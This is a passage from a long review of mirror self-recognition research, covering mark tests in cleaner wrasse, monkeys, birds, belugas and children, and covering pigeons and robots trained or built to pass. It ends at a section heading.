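The cleaner wrasse (*Labroides dimidiatus*) is a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish. In 2019 a group in Osaka led by Masanori Kohda reported that it could pass the mark test. They injected a brown rubbery pigment under the skin of the throat, where a wrasse can see it only by swimming upwards in front of a mirror. The mark resembles one of the tiny crustaceans that wrasse eat. Three of the four fish scraped their throats on a rock after looking in the mirror. They did not scrape them when there was no mirror or when the mark was transparent.

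Gallup and his colleague James Anderson were not convinced. They asked for repeated studies, ideally from different laboratories, a reasonable number of animals that pass, and experiments that rule out other explanations. Like de Waal, who favours a gradualist interpretation of the wrasse results, they suspected that the fish could feel the mark as well as see it.

The Osaka group responded with the 2022 study, in which all 14 new fish passed. The first eight never scraped their throats in any of the three control conditions, but did so 2.3 times an hour when they had a brown mark and a mirror. They scraped the rest of their bodies about 3.5 times an hour throughout, so they had not just become more restless. They also spent about three times as long in the posture that shows the throat in the mirror.

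If the marks itched, the fish would scrape them with or without a mirror. To see how fish respond to an itching mark, the team injected six fish about 3 mm deep instead of less than 1 mm, which left little visible from outside. These fish scraped about as often without a mirror (2.5 times an hour) as with one (2.75 times). The 14 fish with ordinary marks never scraped their throats without a mirror.

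A subtler version of the objection is that the fish feel the mark faintly and scrape if they also see a mark. Six fish received blue, green and brown marks in varying order and scraped only the brown ones, although all three presumably felt the same. Six marked fish also watched another marked fish through a glass partition for two hours, and none scraped. So a faint sensation together with the sight of an apparent parasite was not enough to make them scrape. A critic could still argue that wrasse need the sensation, the brown spot and their own reflection all at once, but a fish that scrapes only when it sees its own reflection has already connected the reflection with its own body.

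The group also tried moving the mirror, as had been done with the two macaques. They put six wrasse that were used to a mirror in a new tank with a mirror at one end, and three days later moved it to the other end. None attacked it.

*Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans* (Kohda, Bshary and colleagues, 2023) investigates what the fish recognise. The researchers photographed ten wrasse and some strangers, and combined the faces of some fish with the bodies of others. Fish that had never seen a mirror attacked their own photograph about as often as a stranger's, roughly 25 times in five minutes. All ten fish then passed the mark test, and their behaviour towards the photographs changed.

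| Photograph | Attacks in five minutes, after passing |
|---|---|
| Own face, own body | 1.4 |
| Own face, stranger's body | 2.1 |
| Stranger's face, own body | 19.0 |
| Stranger's face, stranger's body | 20.2 |

A photograph does not move, so the fish cannot have relied on contingency here and must have used the face. This is good evidence that wrasse acquire knowledge of their own appearance and can use it by itself. They may still have needed contingency detection to acquire it, and Kohda and colleagues themselves suggest that the fish first match movements and only then remember the face. The result therefore does not rule out Mitchell's theory, which is about how an animal recognises its reflection in the first place.

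Fewer attacks might also mean only that the fish had got used to a face they saw every day. Wrasse tolerate neighbours they know, but they attack a neighbour that leaves its territory and comes back. The team therefore took away eight fish's photographs of themselves and of a familiar neighbour for a day, then returned them. The fish attacked the stranger's photograph 17.5 times, the neighbour's 9.1 times and their own 1.5 times. They evidently did not treat their own face as just another neighbour's, but it could still be an unusually familiar and harmless face to them, which would make this simple self-recognition.

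In the last experiment, eight fish that had never carried a mark saw a photograph of themselves with a brown mark on the throat, and six of them scraped their own throats. None did so after seeing an unmarked photograph of themselves or a marked photograph of a familiar fish. Since these fish had nothing in their throats to feel, this answers the objection about itching more directly than the 2022 experiments do. It also comes closest to showing self-identification, because the fish looked for the mark on themselves. But the numbers are small, with one fish producing 14 of the 22 scrapes and three others scraping only once each. Kobayashi, Kohda and colleagues (2024) extend the claim from the face to the size of the body in *Cleaner fish with mirror self-recognition capacity precisely realize their body size*.

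The speed at which wrasse learn is still puzzling. In 2022 the group also marked nine fish before they first saw a mirror. Five of them scraped their throats within two hours, though later and less often than fish with mirror experience. Gallup's results with two control chimpanzees had suggested that animals new to mirrors would not do this, and the group expected sceptics to conclude that scraping is not evidence of self-recognition.

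By 2025 the same group had come to see fast learning as evidence that the fish recognise themselves. Sogawa and colleagues marked nine wrasse, uncovered a mirror for the first time and filmed the fish, whose responses came in stages that never overlapped. Seven attacked the reflection, typically for about nine minutes. After a calmer period, all nine approached the mirror and gazed at it while leaning or lining themselves up with it, which the group counts as contingency testing. Six scraped their throats within two hours, usually about ten minutes after the last of these tests, and a seventh did so later.

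Sogawa and colleagues infer that wrasse have a sense of self before they meet a mirror, because associative learning would take longer than two hours. But two hours is a long time in a small tank with a reflection that copies every movement, and nobody has shown that a fish could not learn in that time that the reflection moves when it does.

In the days after they first scraped their throats, the fish began to swim in strange patterns along the glass. Three of them picked up pieces of shrimp, dropped them beside the mirror and followed them down while watching the reflection. Sogawa and colleagues think the fish were finding out how mirrors work. If so, a wrasse can recognise itself before it understands much about mirror correspondence, which would complete the double dissociation with macaques. Sogawa and colleagues did not test whether fish that had just scraped their throats for the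 first time could use a mirror to find hidden food, which would be needed to confirm this.

In the 2019, 2022 and 2023 studies, 27 of the 28 fish that had time to get used to a mirror passed the mark test, a much higher pass rate than that of chimpanzees. The main weakness is that one group and its collaborators produced all these results, so Gallup and Anderson are still waiting for another laboratory to replicate them.

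### Rhesus monkeys with head implants

Rajala, Reininger and colleagues (2010) made the finding reported in *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror* by accident. Their monkeys had head implants for recording brain activity, and two of them used small mirrors to look at the implant while they groomed around it. In the standard mark test, both of these monkeys ignored the dye on their faces.

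The team then compared how five monkeys behaved when a small mirror was uncovered and when it was covered with black plastic. They filmed the monkeys before cleaning the implants each day, so that a sore scalp would not prompt grooming. The monkeys touched the area around the implant and their genitals nearly ten times as often when the mirror was uncovered. When they were given a mirror large enough to show their whole bodies, they looked behind it at first, but their social responses died down within the first session. Two monkeys that looked in a mirror on the day after surgery tried to pull the post off their heads.

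These monkeys reached the stage of self-directed behaviour but still failed the mark test. Rajala and colleagues think that a spot of dye is too trivial to interest a monkey, while an implant is a "super mark" that gives it a reason to look. They did not see monkeys without implants use the mirror in this way. But a monkey can also feel an implant, and de Waal, Gallup and Anderson all worry that a monkey that feels and sees the same thing at once may learn where to reach without recognising itself. This objection is less convincing when a monkey uses the mirror to inspect its genitals. One monkey had its implant temporarily removed to avoid an infection, and it kept using the mirror, inspecting its genitals instead.

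Macaques do touch dye on their own wrists, which counts against the idea that they fail the mark test for lack of motivation. Perhaps a mark has to be more striking before a monkey will bother to find it with a mirror. Rajala and colleagues' results fit that idea, but they could have tested it by giving the same monkeys marks ranging from faint to obvious that the monkeys could see but not feel.

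### Wild baboons

Ahmad and colleagues' experiment with wild baboons has by far the largest sample of these monkey studies, and it directly tests whether the animals are motivated to touch the mark. When the laser spot was on a hand or foot, the baboons touched it in 64 percent of 123 tests. When it was on the face or ear, they touched it once in 103 tests without a mirror and once in 135 tests of 51 baboons with one. The mirror made no difference, although the baboons were clearly interested in the spot.

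The baboons also seemed to know what a mirror does. Some sat at an angle to it and looked back and forth between the reflected surroundings and the real ones. Others startled when a dominant animal appeared in the mirror, then looked over their shoulders to check. Adult males occasionally made friendly faces at their reflections from very close up, which two real males would be unlikely to do. These are anecdotes, and a baboon that looked over its shoulder may have heard something. But they suggest that baboons understand mirror correspondence, and can perhaps tell their reflection from a stranger, without identifying it as themselves.

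The baboons' limited experience with mirrors weakens this conclusion. Before a typical mirror test, the animal had spent about 15 minutes in front of a mirror, and even the most experienced had spent only 200 minutes, compared with ten days for Gallup's chimpanzees. The tests lasted no more than 90 seconds, and Ahmad and colleagues did not check whether the spot was visible in the mirror from every angle. They also point out that the baboons may have been too fascinated by the mirror to pay attention to the spot. The control rules out indifference to laser spots but not these other explanations.

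### Roosters and other birds

Roosters tend to give an alarm call when they see a hawk, but mostly when another chicken is there to hear it. In *Roosters do not warn the bird in the mirror*, Hillemacher, Ocklenburg and colleagues (2023) projected the silhouette of a hawk onto the ceiling three times while a rooster stood alone, beside a mirror or beside another rooster. A rooster that took its reflection for another bird should have given the alarm call beside the mirror.

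The 58 roosters tested in all three conditions averaged 0.29 calls when alone, 0.43 at the mirror and 1.33 beside another rooster. To check whether smells or sounds mattered, the team also tested 28 of the birds with a second rooster hidden behind the mirror, and they averaged 0.39 calls. The roosters therefore called mainly when they could see another rooster, rather than their own reflection.

A subset of 18 roosters also took a mark test, with pink powder under the beak, and none passed. Touches to the marked area made up 21 percent of their touches to their own bodies when they had both the mark and the mirror, and between 16 and 17 percent in the control conditions, a difference that chance could easily explain. The roosters turned their heads more in front of a mirror, but they did not go through the usual stages from social to self-directed behaviour.

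Hillemacher and colleagues suggest that chickens may recognise their reflections, but acknowledge that the roosters might have seen a strange bird that did not behave normally. The roosters may also not have taken the reflection for a bird at all, since they behaved at the mirror much as they did when alone. The obvious control would be a mirror angled to show the rooster a companion instead of itself. If the rooster called to warn the companion's reflection but not its own, it would have simple self-recognition. If it called to warn neither, the result would show only that roosters do not warn reflections.

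Evidence for full self-recognition in birds is weaker than it once looked. Two of five magpies passed in 2008, but when other researchers repeated the experiment, most of the touches to the mark happened in front of a plain board rather than a mirror. One laboratory reported that house crows pass, but when Parishar and colleagues tested five, none responded to the mark. Two of the six zebra finches they tested preened near the mark while facing the mirror, but the researchers could not rule out ordinary grooming.

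### Beluga whales

The beluga study is new, but it uses recordings made in 2001 of four females at the New York Aquarium. Two hardly approached the mirror. The others, Natasha and her daughter Maris, began to show what the researchers count as self-directed behaviour after a little over two hours of exposure. They rolled over, stretched their necks and, most often, blew bubbles and bit them. Natasha did these things 35 times at the mirror and four times at the clear panel, while Maris did them 68 times at the mirror and never at the panel. The difference is large, but a whale biting bubbles at a mirror is not obviously looking at itself.

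A whale cannot touch a mark, so it passes by turning the marked part of its body towards the mirror. Maris passed none of her 15 mark tests. Natasha passed one of the 13 that the researchers could analyse. In that test the mark was behind her right ear, and she kept that area towards the mirror for 85 percent of her time there, up from 35 percent before the marking. She never turned an invisible sham mark towards the glass in 24 early tests, 15 at the mirror and nine at the clear panel, or in three later ones.

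One pass in so many attempts is hard to interpret. If each test had a one-in-twenty chance of an accidental pass, a whale that took 13 tests would pass at least one about half the time. Natasha also preferred to look at the mirror with her right eye, and the mark was on her right side. Before she first turned the mark towards the mirror, she had pressed the marked area against the glass on six of nine laps of the pool, so she may have been able to feel it.

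Researchers have long argued about the same criterion in dolphins. *Through the looking glass* addressed it by marking around both of a dolphin's eyes at once, with visible dye on one side and transparent dye on the other, so that touch alone would give the animal no reason to favour the visible mark. A similar design would have made Natasha's pass more convincing. The belugas may have reached the stage of self-directed behaviour, and Natasha may have gone further.

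### What a pass and a failure can show

| Animal | Result of the mark test | Furthest point it seems to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | About 40% of 97, or nine of 92, depending on the count | Some individuals find the mark by mirror |
| Cleaner wrasse, used to mirrors | 27 of 28 with a brown mark; none of six with blue or green | Nearly all find a mark that looks like a parasite |
| Cleaner wrasse, new to mirrors | Five of nine in 2022 and six of nine in 2025, within two hours | The two that never passed in 2025 stopped at contingency testing |
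| Rhesus monkey with implant | None of two | Inspects its own body by mirror |
| Wild baboon | One touch in 135 tests of 51 animals | Mirror correspondence, judging by anecdotes |
| Rooster | None of 18 | Does not treat its reflection as a companion |
| Beluga | One of two, in one test of 13 | Self-directed behaviour, possibly the mark |
| Eurasian jay | Not tested | Brief contingency testing in a few birds |

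An animal that passes a well-controlled mark test has used a reflection to find something on its own body. Some chimpanzees and most of the wrasse tested have done this, whether or not Heyes is right that it takes no thought about oneself. A pass is weaker evidence about the species, since other members may fail. A pass rate is weaker still, because it depends on which mark the experimenters chose and how long they left the mirror in place.

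The wrasse also show that failing a mark test can be weak evidence against self-recognition. The same six fish scraped at brown marks and ignored blue and green ones, and their ability to recognise themselves is very unlikely to have changed between injections. If Kohda's group had used green pigment in 2019, the wrasse would probably have been counted among the many species that fail. Even when the mark interests the animals, as the laser spot interested the baboons, a failure does not show which component of self-recognition is missing.

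Sogawa and colleagues also propose that pigs, rhesus monkeys and several other animals that use mirrors but fail the mark test have already recognised themselves, and that the test misses it. They base this on the finding that wrasse scraped their throats before exploring how the mirror works. But other species may not follow the same order, and the macaques with the moved mirror show that an animal can grow calm in front of its reflection without knowing whose it is. Doubts about a failed test justify trying a better one, such as one using a mark that matters to the species, rather than counting the animal as having passed.

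## Animals trained, and robots built, to pass the mark test

When an animal fails the mark test, experimenters can teach it what they think it lacks and test it again. If it then passes, the abilities they taught are enough to produce the behaviour, together with whatever the animal could do already, but untrained animals may not use the same abilities. In *On Pigeons and People* (1981), the psychologist Robert Epstein, who helped to run the best-known experiment of this kind, compares the method to Stanley Miller's chemistry experiments of the 1950s. Miller recreated conditions thought to be typical of the early Earth and obtained amino acids, which made one account of the origin of life more plausible but did not prove that life began that way. Epstein concedes in *The Self-Concept and Other Daemons* (1982) that training that produces human-like behaviour in pigeons need not be what produces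 it in humans. A failure after training shows even less, since the trainers may have guessed wrongly about what the animal needed or taught it badly.

### Epstein's pigeons

Epstein, Robert Lanza and B. F. Skinner published their pigeon experiment in 1981. Skinner, the leading behaviourist of his time, preferred to explain animals' behaviour by their history of rewards rather than by anything like a self-concept. The three wanted to show that an animal could pass the mark test without one. *The Self-Concept and Other Daemons* (Epstein and Koerner, 1986) describes how the team taught three pigeons two separate skills over ten days.

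One skill the pigeons learned was pecking at dots on their own bodies, which pigeons do not normally do. The experimenters stuck blue dots, one at a time, on parts of the body that the pigeon could see, and gave it food for pecking them. There was no mirror in the chamber during this training. By the end, each bird would look itself over, find the dot and peck it.

The other skill was using a mirror to locate dots elsewhere. The experimenters added a mirror and rewarded the pigeon for pecking at blue dots on the walls and floor. They then flashed the dots only briefly, so that the bird had to peck where a dot had been. Finally, they flashed a dot only when the pigeon was facing the mirror, and rewarded the pigeon with food if it turned round and pecked the right place. The birds spent less than 15 hours in total with the mirror, and never had a dot on their bodies while the mirror was present.

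For the test, the experimenters stuck a dot on each pigeon's breast and put a white bib around its neck. The dot was just visible in the mirror below the edge of the bib when the bird stood upright, but the bib covered the dot when the bird lowered its head to look at it. None of the three pigeons pecked at the dot during three minutes without a mirror. Once the experimenters uncovered the mirror, each bird began within seconds to bob and peck towards the part of the bib that hid the dot. Observers counted 29 such movements in three minutes, although the birds got no food for them. None of the birds pecked at the places on the walls and floor where dots had appeared before, and one that wore the bib without a dot did not bob or peck towards the bib.

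Gallup objected that an animal should start using the mirror to explore its body before anyone marks it, and the pigeons had not done so. They had learned to peck at their bodies without a mirror and to use a mirror to find dots that were not on their bodies, and they combined the two skills themselves. *When Does a Consciousness Test Not Test for Consciousness?*, a 2014 article in the magazine Nautilus, compares them to a student who passes a history exam by memorising the answers, but the pigeons had not been taught the combination that the test requires. Pigeons can also combine other skills. Epstein and his colleagues taught some to push a small box around and, separately, to climb on a box and peck a toy banana. When the banana hung out of reach, the birds pushed the box underneath it and climbed up.

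A better objection is that the pigeons did not need to recognise anyone. They had learned that a dot in the mirror corresponds to a real place where they should peck, and the breast may have been another such place. They also needed no expectation of how they normally look, because days of getting food for pecking blue dots had given them a motive to peck. According to *Mirror Self-Recognition in Pigeons*, pigeons can detect that something moves in time with them but do not understand that the reflection is themselves, and this training did not teach them that.

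*Further reflections on mirror-usage by pigeons*, a 1994 chapter by Roger Thompson and a colleague, gives an example from a Winnie-the-Pooh film. Pooh, a stuffed bear, uses a mirror to mend a seam on his back that he cannot otherwise see, then turns to his reflection and says "Thank you."

### Repeating the pigeon experiment

Thompson and two other researchers had already tried to repeat the experiment in 1982. They had great difficulty training their two pigeons and gave up on one after nearly a year. Epstein and Koerner blame the training, and report that Thompson told Epstein he had "no doubt" about the original result. Thompson and Contie reported further failures in 1986 and 1994. In 1984, Cheney succeeded with all four of his pigeons, although his trainers were not very experienced.

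Uchino and Watanabe succeeded with two more pigeons in *Self-recognition in pigeons revisited* (2014). They considered it crucial that both skills used the same movement (pecking) and earned the same reward (food), and that the birds had plenty of practice in each. After three successful experiments with nine birds, it is hard to doubt that trained pigeons can pass the mark test. But if the movements have to match, the birds may be combining two well-practised habits without concluding anything about the bird in the mirror. An animal that had reached such a conclusion should be able to act on it in more than one way.

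Epstein thinks that learning about mirrors also explains why untrained chimpanzees pass. Epstein and Koerner suggest how a chimpanzee could learn without a teacher. It might happen to clean its teeth while looking in a mirror, see its hand move, feel the food come loose, and find that it does better when it follows the image. Gradually, the image would come to guide its movements. They say that a chimpanzee or child that passed while lacking one of the pigeons' two skills would count against their explanation.

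Macaques are a problem for this account because they seem to have both skills and still fail. In an experiment Epstein and Koerner describe, a rhesus monkey and her infant lived with a mirror for over 1,000 hours before the experimenters marked both on the brow and belly. The mother touched the mark on her own belly, and the infant groomed the mark on its mother's brow, but neither touched its own brow. Other macaques have used mirrors to find things. Epstein suggests that macaques move too fast to discover how mirrors work, but this cannot be true of macaques that have already learned to use one. He could reply that the monkeys that used mirrors were mostly not the ones that failed the mark test, and that finding food by mirror takes less precision than finding a spot on one's face.

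The case of a gorilla called Mopie is closer to that of the pigeons. Anderson and Gallup (2015), reviewing attempts to promote or engineer self-recognition in primates, report that he failed a mark test and later learned to trade coloured stickers for food, peeling them off the walls and his own body. After looking in a mirror, he found a sticker on his head and traded that too. The experimenters then replaced the stickers with a laser spot and rewarded him for touching it. He touched a spot under his chin that he could see only in the mirror, but ignored one on his head. Training may have given him a reason to look for stickers, but he did not reliably find the marks the mirror showed on his body.

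### Training macaques to link what they see and feel

Liangtang Chang, Neng Gong and their colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Neuroscience ran two experiments with rhesus monkeys. In the first, published in 2015, monkeys sat in front of a mirror while a laser put a spot of light on their faces. The laser irritated the skin, so the monkeys could feel the spot as well as see it, and they learned to touch it. After two to five weeks, they also touched harmless light spots and odourless dye that they could only see.

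Back in their cages, five of the seven trained monkeys touched marks on their faces or ears, then looked at or sniffed their fingers. They also used the mirror, without being trained to, to explore parts of their bodies they could not normally see. Four monkeys that had got used to the mirror without this training did none of these things. The Institute of Neuroscience's *Monkeys Can Learn to See Themselves in the Mirror* presents the result as hopeful for people who cannot recognise themselves because of a brain disorder.

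Anderson and Gallup are not persuaded that any monkey has shown self-recognition, with or without training, and they think the trained macaques only simulate it. As *Robot in the mirror* (Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues, 2020) explains, an animal trained with rewards may learn to touch the mark without either identifying itself in the mirror or noticing that the mark does not belong on its face. This is a serious worry about the 2015 experiment, because the monkeys practised touching spots on their faces before taking a test that consists of touching a spot on the face. A bulletin from the Chinese Academy of Sciences raises this problem when it introduces the second experiment.

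Chang and colleagues (2017) therefore kept the monkeys' faces out of the training. Over several weeks, monkeys sitting in a chair with their heads held still learned to touch a harmless laser spot that they could see only in the mirror, on a board next to them. When the experimenters first shone the spot on their faces, all three monkeys touched it. Unlike untrained monkeys, they also passed the standard mark test, both in the chair and in their home cages, where they again used the mirror to explore unseen parts of their bodies.

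How well these results answer Anderson and Gallup depends on the behaviour. Touching a harmless spot after learning to touch an irritating one in the same place is ordinary generalisation. Going from touching spots on the board to touching spots on the face is more impressive, but Epstein's pigeons made much the same leap. The strongest evidence is that the monkeys explored body parts they could not see directly, because this involved no mark to touch and went beyond anything they had practised. Anderson and Gallup accept this kind of evidence from bonobos, which they say recognise themselves, although the studies they cite included no mark tests. They can reasonably object that the bonobos needed no training, but that objection concerns how the monkeys acquired the behaviour and does not explain why practice with light spots would lead a monkey to inspect other parts of its body.

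So the macaques learned to use the mirror to see their own bodies, not just to touch a spot. On Heyes's theory, this still does not require recognising anyone. A more informative test would show a trained monkey a marked companion through a pane of glass, as Kohda's group did with wrasse. If the monkey then touched its own face, it would be following a rule about spots, whereas touching its face only when it saw its own reflection would show that it had at least connected that reflection with its own body.

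It is also unclear whether the training created an ability or revealed an existing one. Chang and colleagues favour the second view, and suggest that many more species than previously thought may have bodily self-consciousness. They think the monkeys needed a *precise* link between where they saw something in the mirror and where they felt their own bodies were. This could explain why other macaques learned to reach for things using a mirror but still failed the mark test. One could test this explanation by training monkeys to different levels of precision and checking whether the more precise ones were more likely to pass.

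Brain recordings also show that training can link an image with the body. *Which Primates Recognize Themselves in Mirrors?* (Anderson and Gallup, 2011) describes macaques that learned to retrieve food with a tool and then had to watch their hand on a video screen instead of directly. Some neurons that respond to both touch and sight fired when an object approached the hand, whether the monkey saw this directly or on the screen. Anderson and Gallup say it is unclear how this relates to self-recognition that develops naturally. The neurons might respond the same way if the monkey did not know whose hand it was watching.

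*Neural Evidence of Mirror Self-Recognition in the Secondary Somatosensory Cortex of Macaque* (2021) casts some doubt on the idea that macaques merely learn a rewarded habit. The experimenters spent two weeks gently touching a single Japanese macaque and moving her limbs while she sat in front of a full-body mirror. They gave her a little food to keep her calm but never rewarded her for touching herself. She then repeatedly touched laser spots that she could see only in the mirror, and groomed parts of her body that she could not see without it. If more monkeys did the same, it would be difficult to attribute the behaviour to rewards.

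### A robot that finds a mark on its face

With a trained animal, it is hard to tell what the training added to abilities it already had. The builders of a robot have a better record of this, because they have to design each step themselves or arrange for the robot to learn it. Hoffmann and colleagues built a system that lets Nao, a small humanoid robot, touch a mark on its face in front of a mirror. It works as follows:

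1. The builders assume that the robot already knows it is looking at itself. The system contains no step for working this out.
2. The robot learns what its face looks like. A neural network receives the two angles at which the head is turned and tilted, and predicts the image of the face in the mirror. Training reduces the average squared difference between the pixels of the real image *I* and those of the predicted image *Î*, which is L = (1/N) Σ (I − Î)², where N is the number of pixels.
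3. The robot looks for anything unexpected. For each pixel, it compares the current prediction error with the mean error μ and variance σ² from images of the unmarked face, using the score (|I − Î| − μ)/σ². It then picks out the patch that stands out most.
4. The robot reaches for the patch. A second network converts the patch's position in the image into angles for five joints in the head and left arm. To train it, the builders moved the robot by hand into poses in which it touched marks at different places on its face.

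Dividing by the variance in the third step was essential because the network predicts some parts of the face, such as the eyes, less consistently than others. Without this division, many of those parts stood out as much as the mark did.

After tests on simulated images, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a real Nao robot on 800 images of its reflection and stuck Post-it notes on its face. They moved the notes after each reach, and the robot reached for them in their new positions. A second Nao with a very different face could do the same after its own training. The researchers judged the behaviour of the real robots only by watching it, so there is no success rate to compare with those of animals.

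The robot does learn what it looks like, but only because its builders put it in front of a mirror and had it treat whatever face it saw there as its own. Mitchell describes a similar problem for animals, which may have to recognise themselves in a mirror before they can learn what their faces look like.

The builders supplied other abilities as well. They decided that an unexpected patch should trigger a reach, so the robot needed no motivation of its own to touch the mark. They also kept the mirror at a fixed distance, so the robot could learn which arm position goes with which part of the image without understanding how mirrors work. If the builders replaced the mirror with a window and put an identical robot behind it, in the same pose and with a Post-it note on its forehead, the first robot would presumably reach for its own forehead.

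### Robots that recognise what they control

Pablo Lanillos, who also worked on the Nao system, and other colleagues built a robot that addresses the step Hoffmann and colleagues assumed. As Hoffmann and colleagues describe it, the robot learned in front of a mirror to predict what it would sense when it moved. It counted correct predictions as accumulating evidence that it was seeing itself. This let it distinguish itself from an identical robot that moved differently. The Nao system does not check whether the reflection moves with it.

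Sun, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Body Discovery of Embodied AI*, set out a contingency test of this kind in statistical terms, though with simulated bodies and no physical robot. The system sends out commands in random order, including a "do nothing" command, and records how every object in its surroundings changes. For each command and each feature of an object, such as its position, it calculates:

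effect = average change after the command − average change after doing nothing

The system tests whether the effect could be due to chance by repeatedly shuffling the record of when it gave the command and when it did nothing, and recalculating the effect each time. If few of the shuffled effects are as large as the real one, it classifies the object as part of its body.

In this test, a system with a simulated robotic arm found about 98 percent of its own parts, but only about a quarter of the objects it picked out belonged to it. With so many objects and commands to test, some objects will move at the right moments by chance. A stricter threshold raised the share of correct picks to 65 percent.

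The test also shows why contingency detection is not the same as self-identification. Sun and colleagues deliberately count anything the system controls as part of its body, including lights that it can switch on. The robot's reflection also moves on command, so the test on its own would count it as another body part. To use the reflection to find a mark on its face, the robot would have to treat it as an image of the body it already has.

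### Whether anyone has taught or built self-identification

A robot that combined the two systems could first check whether the figure in the mirror moves as it does, and only then learn the figure's face and reach for marks on it. Unlike the Nao system alone, it would ignore an identical robot behind a window unless that robot copied its movements. It would have contingency detection, knowledge of its appearance and at least a rudimentary form of mirror correspondence.

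It is harder to say whether the robot would have self-identification. Boyle allows that an animal might be able to think "that's me" only in front of a mirror, so being unable to do this elsewhere would not rule the robot out. The robot would also treat the figure as itself in the sense that matters for passing, since a mark on the figure would make it reach for its own face. But it would do so because its builders had written a rule that whatever moves in this way shows the robot's own body. Boyle thinks animals find it difficult to connect the figure with themselves, and the robot would not have to discover that connection.

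Training an animal or building a robot can therefore produce most of the components of self-recognition, but neither has clearly produced self-identification. Pigeons can pass the mark test without it, and robot builders have either assumed it or defined it as control. The trained macaques are the best candidates, because they began to explore their own bodies without being rewarded for it. If they did come to recognise themselves, the training did not directly teach them to.

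## Children and patients who have one ability without another

Children acquire the abilities behind the mark test over several years, and adults with brain damage can lose one while keeping others. Unlike macaques, most of these people can say who they think is in the mirror.

### Before the first pass

Amsterdam's 1972 infant version of the mark test uses a spot of rouge on the child's face. Children usually start to pass between 18 and 24 months. *A longitudinal study of the emerging self* (Kristen-Antonow, Sodian and colleagues, 2015) followed children in Munich from nine months to four years. When the children were two, a parent wiped each child's nose or cheek with a cloth that had lipstick on it, and an experimenter used a puppet to draw the child's attention to a mirror. Of 69 children, 68 percent touched the mark (85 percent of girls and 51 percent of boys).

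*Self-Awareness and Other-Awareness II* (Asendorpf, Warkentin and Baudonnière, 1996) compared the rouge test with an alternative procedure at 18 months and found that the rouge test misses some children who recognise themselves, so the share of children who fail it may overstate the share who cannot.

Much younger infants already have some of the components. Bahrick, Moss and Fadil (1996), in *Development of Visual Self-Recognition in Infancy*, showed infants aged two to eight months films of their own face beside films of another infant's. This tests whether infants know their own features, because a recording does not move when they do. According to *Investigating self-recognition in bonobos*, infants as young as five months appear to distinguish video images of themselves from those of their peers. This is simple self-recognition at most, because infants who are often held up to a mirror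 may just find their own faces more familiar.

Some of the evidence that infants detect contingency comes from experiments in which they looked longer at a delayed image of their moving legs than at a live one. *Infants' sense of self revisited* (2025) reports only mixed evidence for this preference from two studies of six-month-olds. The preference is therefore less secure than it once seemed, although infants might notice the difference without preferring either image.

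Touch may help to connect these early abilities with the mark test. The Sector's *That's me in the mirror!* describes how researchers put small vibrating discs on the foreheads and cheeks of toddlers aged about 14 months, who reached up to touch them, first without a mirror and then in front of one. The task resembles the training in which Chang's macaques learned to touch spots that they could both see and feel. Neuroscience News' *Touch and See* reports that self-recognition came about two months earlier than is typical in the children who touched their faces more often. However, these children may have been ahead of the others anyway.

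### Old videos and photographs

A mirror image looks like the child, moves with the child and shows the child's current appearance, whereas a recording watched later only looks like the child. Povinelli, Landau and Perilloux (1996), in *Self-Recognition in Young Children Using Delayed versus Live Feedback*, filmed 42 children aged two to four playing an unusual game, during which an experimenter secretly put a large sticker on each child's head. The children watched the recording about three minutes later. In another experiment, children saw Polaroid photographs of themselves with the sticker, and in a third, one group watched live video and another watched a recording.

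Povinelli thinks that two-year-olds have only a "present self", limited to the here and now, and that a "proper self", with a past and a future, develops at about four. If he is right, children pass the mark test about two years before they understand that they continue through time, so passing takes less self-understanding than Gallup's theory requires.

A child who watches an old video has to draw a conclusion about the present, whoever is in the video. Suddendorf, in *Children's Understanding of the Relation Between Delayed Video Representation and Current Reality*, therefore gave 40 children in New Zealand a second task that had nothing to do with their own bodies. While the child was looking at a book, an experimenter put a teddy bear in a box that was visible to the camera but not to the child. The child watched the recording and could then go and find the bear.

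| What the child saw | Age | Found the sticker or bear | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker in a mirror | 3 years | 85% | Povinelli and colleagues |
| Sticker on live video | 2½ to 3½ years | 67% | Povinelli and colleagues |
| Sticker on a recording | 2½ to 3½ years | 37% | Povinelli and colleagues |
| Sticker on a recording | 2, 3 and 4 years | 0%, 25% and 75% | Povinelli and colleagues |
| Sticker in a photograph | 3 and 4 years | 37% and 87% | Povinelli and colleagues |
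| Sticker on a recording | 3 and 4 years | 55% and 75% | Suddendorf |
| Teddy bear on a recording | 3 and 4 years | 50% and 80% | Suddendorf |

The children had as much trouble finding the bear as finding the sticker. They had no general difficulty with video, since 87.5 percent of them picked the right cup after watching a recording of someone hiding a sticker under it. They seem to have had trouble using a recording to discover something they did not expect. A three-year-old who sees a sticker on her head in an old video might also assume that it is gone by now. These results seriously weaken the case for a "proper self" that appears at four, because finding a bear in a box does not require a sense of one's own past.

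In Suddendorf's study, six children found the sticker but not the bear, and six found the bear but not the sticker. These results do not establish a double dissociation, because a child who is just beginning to manage such tasks will sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, and this alone would produce a few children of each kind. Performance on the two tasks was also positively correlated. To show a real dissociation, Suddendorf would have had to repeat both tasks and find that the same children kept failing the same one.

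The lack of contingency, the match between felt and seen movements, may still matter. *Orangutans (Pongo pygmaeus) recognize their own past actions* cites an experiment in which three-year-olds could not recognise their own actions on a video delayed by two seconds. That delay is long enough to spoil the match, but too short for a child's sense of the past to make much difference.

Suddendorf's experiment also separates two things that full self-recognition combines. All but four children correctly said who was on the screen, by name or as "me", while 14 failed to find the sticker. At least ten children therefore identified themselves without using this to guide their behaviour. (A child who says her own name may, of course, only be labelling a picture.)

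Young children find it harder to recognise themselves in live video than in a mirror, even though both images move when they do. *Mirror, Peephole and Video* describes an experiment in which three-year-olds did as well with live video as two-year-olds did with a mirror. The gap remained when the experimenters made the two images more alike in size and symmetry and reduced the opportunity for eye contact. Yet in the paper's main experiment, children found a hidden token more often with live video than with a mirror. Video therefore seems to cause children difficulty with their own image but not with other things, although the two results come from different experiments. Experience could explain this, since most children have seen themselves in mirrors all their lives, but as Suddendorf points out, what they see on television usually has nothing to do with them.

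### Stickers on disguised legs

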